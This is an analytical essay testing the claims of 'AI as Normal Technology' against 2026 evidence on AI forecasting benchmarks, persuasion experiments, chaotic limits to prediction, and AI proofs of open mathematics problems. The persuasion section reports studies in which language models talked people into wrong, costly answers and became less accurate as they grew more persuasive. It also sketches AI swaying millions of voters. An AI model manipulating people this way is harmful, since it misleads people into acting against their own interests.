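Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They doubt that species can be ranked by intelligence, and argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. They think humans get this power mainly from knowledge and tools, and that AI is another such tool, so an AI should be compared with a person who also has AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than that person.

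In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but they attribute this mainly to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. In other tasks, they argue, much of the error comes from chance and can't be removed, and people have already removed most of the rest. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

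*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that by definition a person with AI can't fall behind AI, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person. Garry Kasparov argued for about two decades that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but from around 2013 the human added nothing. The paper's objection is a good one, because someone who copies all of Stockfish's moves will play as well as Stockfish without understanding any of them, and a minister who can only repeat an AI's advice isn't checking it.

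The forecasting prediction mostly avoids this problem because it assumes the humans have only simple tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that irreducible error can change. Better polls reduce it, and AI might help people discover better methods, which would improve human performance too. They expect the gap to stay small because enormous amounts of calculation don't improve forecasting the way they improve chess.

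Scott Alexander objected that evolution is unlikely to have made human brains as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never thought forecasting ability was biological, and asked whether he thought they meant that a time traveller from the African savanna could predict elections. Their reply answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that training and tools have made people as good at forecasting as possible.

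### What a forecasting score can show

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could get, an event has a probability *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

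The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If *p* is 70%, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% can expect 0.22, which is only slightly worse. So even a perfect forecaster's score would not look spectacular, and a fairly large difference in judgement may produce only a small gap in scores.

Nobody knows *p* for an election or a war, so we can't calculate how close the best forecasters are to the limit. We can only see whether AI forecasts better than they do.

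### AI against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well people and AI systems predict future events. Its index, based on Brier scores, gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for answering 50% to every question. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scores 68.9. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61.

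AI caught up quickly with expert human forecasters. The original *ForecastBench* paper (2024) found that expert forecasters beat the best language model. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would draw level in November 2026. In July 2026, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from the company Cassi AI at the top.

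Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. The AIs answered different questions two years later, and the institute has to adjust for that. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the criticism is fair. It also matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was specifically about teams, because teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

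Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the forecasters could see the current market price, which works as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on these questions than if they had copied the price. After correcting for the number of entries tested, Dominus found none that demonstrably beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9. People and machines may therefore look similar on these questions partly because they both started from the market price.

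Prediction market forecasts can still be improved. On the day before the US elections of November 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 Senate races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters scored better either way. Sixteen races are too few to prove much, and the comparison included no AI.

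The forecasting site Metaculus runs a better test, in which people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

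The bots gained nearly 19 points on the professionals between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but only one more by the summer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts a levelling-off like this. But Wilson's figures imply that the bots' true level could easily be six points above or below the professionals', so the bots may still be improving fast.

#### Whether speed matters

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, speed matters more in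 forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed, because it lets a forecaster use evidence that would otherwise go unread.

He also doubts that AI is near its ceiling, since some of its failures are as simple as not being able to open certain web pages. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, including first. De Neufville treats this more as an exhibition than as a strict test.

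#### Whether the prediction has failed

*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that both predictions are already failing. Its evidence on forecasting was that language models had overtaken the general public and were on course to match superforecasters by mid-2027. But to refute Narayanan and Kapoor, AI would have to beat the experts by a meaningful margin, not just match them.

Alexander, who usually disagrees with the two, admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he had never found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He called it a great test case. If AI matches the best human forecasters and stops there, it may also stop at the human level in persuasion and research. If it surpasses them, we should expect it to surpass the best humans elsewhere too. He thought we would have a decisive answer within two years.

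By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on standard questions but is weaker on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. He also writes that both humans and AIs keep underestimating AI progress. Top forecasters have done so every year, and in summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it did in September.

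One surprising event that forecasters gave a 5% chance proves little, and some experts deny there is a pattern. But if forecasters are wrong in the same direction year after year, the error isn't due to chance and somebody could correct it. On this subject, at least, the best human forecasters don't seem to have reached the limit of accuracy.

### Experiments on persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is harder to test because it is about getting people to act against their own interests. In many experiments, people only report whether they have changed their minds, and they lose nothing by doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an evaluation in which an AI asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and note that people often give to charity anyway.

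The reply's main evidence is an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They had 900 people debate set topics online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person. GPT-4 was already an old model when the study was published. But the human debaters had no special training, and the participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

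Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to the prediction in another 2025 experiment, with 1,242 people. Participants could earn money for correct answers in a quiz, while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants went along with Claude about 46% of the time and with people about 35% of the time. Following the wrong advice cost them a little money, and they didn't know they were acting against their interests.

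This is evidence against the prediction, but the human persuaders were again ordinary people, while the prediction was about trained ones. Professional fraudsters can persuade victims to hand over their savings, but it would be unethical to test an AI against them with real savings.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases suggest that chatbots can contribute to disastrous decisions, but they don't show that chatbots are more persuasive than people, since cult leaders and abusive partners have also driven people to such acts.

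Larger models seem to become more persuasive only gradually. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and found that models shifted political opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more with each tenfold increase in computation. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If this pattern continued, a model with a million times as much computation would shift opinions by about ten points more, which would be a large effect in politics but far short of the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

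### Chaos and the weather

In chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every day. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so measurements a million times more accurate would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 more days. Another million-fold improvement would again add about 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones.

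More intelligence doesn't remove this limit. The AI Impacts essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more generally that chaos makes some predictions impossible, however capable the predictor is.

Forecasts could still improve within this limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of past weather, beat the main forecast of Europe's leading weather centre on 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2025 the company reported that a newer model predicted the position of a tropical cyclone five days ahead about as accurately as the centre's system did three and a half days ahead. The AI models started from much the same measurements, so they improved mostly by making better use of existing information. After decades of work, professional forecasters were still at least a day and a half short of the limit, but an improvement of that size is far from enough to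 predict next year's storms.

Politics may be similar. When a reader raised chaos as an objection on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that we can't predict the weather six months ahead, but we can predict it six days ahead and can often tell whether a strong El Niño is coming. He accepted that there is a limit to prediction, but didn't know whether the best current forecasts are close to it or far short of it.

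An AI could also act without a precise forecast, so the limits on what it can predict are not the same as the limits on what it can control. People can build a roof without knowing which days it will rain next March. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

### A small edge, many times

Even if human forecasts are close to the maximum possible accuracy, AI could have a large advantage over humans. A forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 70% gets a Brier score that is, on average, only 0.01 worse than that of someone who says 70%. But if a bet that pays £1 costs 60p, someone who knows the true chance can buy it and expect to make 10p, a return of 17%.

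Repetition then makes the result much more certain. A single even-odds bet that a player has a 52% chance of winning is close to a coin toss. After 1,000 independent bets like this, the player has about a 90% chance of being ahead. After 10,000 bets, the chance of not being ahead is less than one in 10,000.

AI systems can exploit this well because their forecasts are fast and cheap. Alexander tried a system from the AI company FutureSearch, which took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance of halving the number of colds by 2040, citing 212 sources. A team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Another founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million, about 16 doublings, in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander doesn't think such bots are much more accurate than the best people, but they can bet on hundreds of markets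 every week.

The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already made most of the easy profits and rivals were using similar systems. An edge in accuracy is less useful once everyone has it, or in a contest that happens only once. A general who is right 52% of the time still loses nearly half of all wars, and may not be able to fight again after losing the first.

Persuasion can be applied at scale in elections, as forecasting can in markets. A good canvasser might have 30 conversations in an evening, while an AI could have millions at once. If it talked to 20 million voters and persuaded one in a hundred to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 400,000 votes, enough to decide a close national election. The AI would not need to be more persuasive than the canvasser, as long as voters were willing to talk to it and the other side had nothing similar.

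## What AI results on open problems show

In forecasting, AI has so far only matched the best people. But in the second half of 2026, AI systems solved several mathematics problems that experts had worked on for decades. Nobody has shown that these systems outperform people at nearly everything, so they may not be superintelligent. But their results are direct evidence of what happens when an AI does something the best humans had not.

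For each result, we can ask whether human experts had failed at the problem and whether they can now follow the solution. No ape has ever followed any human science. If people couldn't find a proof but can follow the AI's, the AI is ahead of them roughly as a great mathematician is ahead of a good one. The gap between AI and humans would start to look like the one between humans and apes if experts tried for years and still couldn't follthe solution.

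| Problem | What it asks | What AI proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Can the equations of fluid flow produce infinite speeds from a smooth start? | Yes, with a smooth outside force (September) and without one (November) |
| 3SUM | How fast can a computer tell whether three numbers in a long list add up to zero? | Slightly faster than experts had assumed possible (October) |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory | Does the theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force make mathematical sense, and does it imply a minimum mass? | It makes sense (October); the question about mass was still open in late November |
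| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Can a quantum computer answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer? | No, for most data (November) |
| Riemann hypothesis | How closely do the prime numbers follow a simple estimate of how common they are? | About as closely as if chance had scattered them (November) |

### Proofs that experts have followed

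The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009, and some researchers built careers around trying to prove it. The conjecture is roughly that if a fairly simple formula's answer varies as its input bits change, at least one of those bits must noticeably affect the answer. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, look for the next one that matters, and continue until the remaining data hardly affects the answer. This lets it imitate a quantum computer without reading vastly more data.

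A startup called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to find a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Four researchers at MIT and Stanford then worked through the proof and explained it in four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). So humans can follow a proof they had failed to find. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thought it very likely that people would have proved the conjecture with some more years.

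With 3SUM, people went further and improved on an AI's proof. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and many experts assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. An internal Anthropic model proved that one could. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which gives an exponent of 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers this saves about 1% of the steps, so the result matters only to theory. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams had to understand the proof to strengthen it, whereas the chimpanzees who learned to work the peanut machine from a trained companion never improved on what they had seen.

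A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof within about a month. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. They must have followed much of the argument to recognise where it came from.

### The Riemann hypothesis

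The estimate in the Riemann hypothesis gives each number *x* a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. It predicts about 78,630 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis is that the error up to any number *n* is never much larger than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in a different form in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it.

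On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker, and a second, independently written checker confirmed everything the main theorems depend on. Neither found an error (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared the same day, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

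The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the clearest case so far of a proof that people can't follow. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Even Alpöge admitted to presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The written version is about 60,000 pages long (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

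But much of that length was unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, although it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Some theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read, but the length of the first proof is poor evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.

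Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects people to take years to extract the ideas because people "move only at biological speeds". If he is right, the answer to the second question is "not yet", which is very different from the answer for apes. But people would still need years to catch up with what a mathematician and an AI had put together in a few months.

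### How much was the AI's own work

It is harder to say that humans had failed at a problem when humans did part of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to try it, after which, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, although it made progress on a related problem. The later attempt succeeded because the model was better, because Alpöge guided it, or quite possibly for both reasons.

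Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. If each agent worked only as fast as a person, that was about 440 working years of effort. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work that he and Alpöge had done. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

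Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used AI heavily, and they were extending an approach developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes it as repeatedly adding small, fast ripples to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each ripple until it dominates, and then a finer one is added. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone, so at least the strategy is well within the reach of human experts. People were close to the solution whether or not OpenAI's agents got their method from this work. If the agents did, people supplied an important part of the solution; otherwise, the agents independently arrived at about the same place as the leading humans at about the same time.

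In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge removed the outside force from the problem, again with a lot of help from AI. Their proof followed one of the routes that experts had expected, as Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They used a computer to build an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one existed nearby.

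AI's lead in speed is easier to see than its lead in ideas. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to turn OpenAI's 166-page paper into a form that Lean could check. OpenAI took 17 hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 10,000 agents working for 17 hours would put in 170,000 hours in total, but 10,000 people couldn't have divided up the job and finished it in that time.

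### Strange ideas and bad writing

On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even getting reasonably close to the best answer is extremely hard for many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She described the new proof's central construction as "some alien craziness".

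An expert's confusion on the first evening is very weak evidence about the limits of human understanding. Most of her complaints were about the writing, and human authors also write papers that nobody can read. The paper cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining why they applied. OpenAI's Astra model gave her a clear statement of some of the paper's main claims when she asked, and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) made similar complaints about the whole release. These included missing credit for other people's ideas and errors serious enough to require a retraction.

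People may also think they have followed a proof when they haven't. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution doesn't correspond to the written one. Someone could understand the written proof and still not know the argument the computer checked.

Moshkovitz, Rubinstein and the four researchers who explained the Aaronson–Ambainis proof all used AI models to help them read. This still counts as following a proof if they can then explain and check it themselves, just as students can learn a theorem from a teacher. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp and share, so they call the Riemann result an empty triumph (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). They are right that checking a proof by computer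 doesn't give anyone understanding, but calling the result empty seems too harsh, since we now know that the hypothesis is true.

### Biology and the wait for experiments

AI's results in biology are less impressive so far. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and biologists have adapted for editing genes. If the agents worked at human speed, the search would have taken one person about ten working years.

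But humans may have already solved this problem. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, calling Claude's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

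As of early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, so it hardly matters whether people can follow the discovery. Biologists have to grow cells to find out, which takes longer than the hours a mathematician may need to get a proof checked. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck.

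How much this limits a superintelligence depends on whether it could manage with fewer experiments. A project that needs ten rounds, each with one month of thinking and two months in the laboratory, would take 30 months. An AI that thought instantly would cut that only to 20 months. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only four rounds, it would finish in eight. The survey shows that scientists now have more ideas than they can test, but it doesn't show whether AI is getting better at choosing which to test first.

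### What the results say about the size of the gap

One reading of these results is that AI is ahead of us in speed and reach but not in comprehension. Experts have followed several of the proofs, and the Riemann proof is getting shorter, as David Deutsch's argument predicts. But people may still be unable to keep up. If four experts needed three weeks to work through each of the 372 problems that OpenAI solved in October, the total would be about 90 years of work for one person, and OpenAI could release another batch before the experts finished. People might be able to understand any single AI discovery and still not understand most of them.

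The test is also biased towards this reading, because humans chose the problems. Mathematicians could already state the Riemann hypothesis and knew many of the tools used in its proof. If AI ever has ideas that no human can grasp, they are more likely to appear in answers to questions no human has thought to ask.

Another reading is that these systems are only slightly above us, so their results are weak evidence about later ones. The October release supports this to some extent. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, and that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. If an AI is only a little better than the best mathematicians, we should expect them to be able to follow its work. Chimpanzees could probably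 have copied the tools of a human ancestor only slightly cleverer than they were, but that would have been little evidence that they could understand telescopes. Similarly, people's ability to follow today's AI proofs is only weak evidence that they will be able to follow those of a much more capable AI.

Some of the November results make "slightly" look like an understatement. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n* by *n* grids of numbers. OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, though many experts had been extremely confident that it was 2. Aaronson (2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*) had never expected proving that the exponent was above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a conjecture that researchers had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus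 NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

AI might also have started with the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky accepts that this was a reasonable suspicion about earlier results, but argues that it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. People had named that problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He is right about mathematics, but mathematics as a whole may be unusually easy for AI because a computer can check the answers. Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*) raises the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than people on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, so AI's lead seems uneven.

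The speed of change is a stronger reason not to treat the present gap as final. In 2025, mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it slightly improved the best known results for 23. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The paper describing the results came out in November 2025, a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
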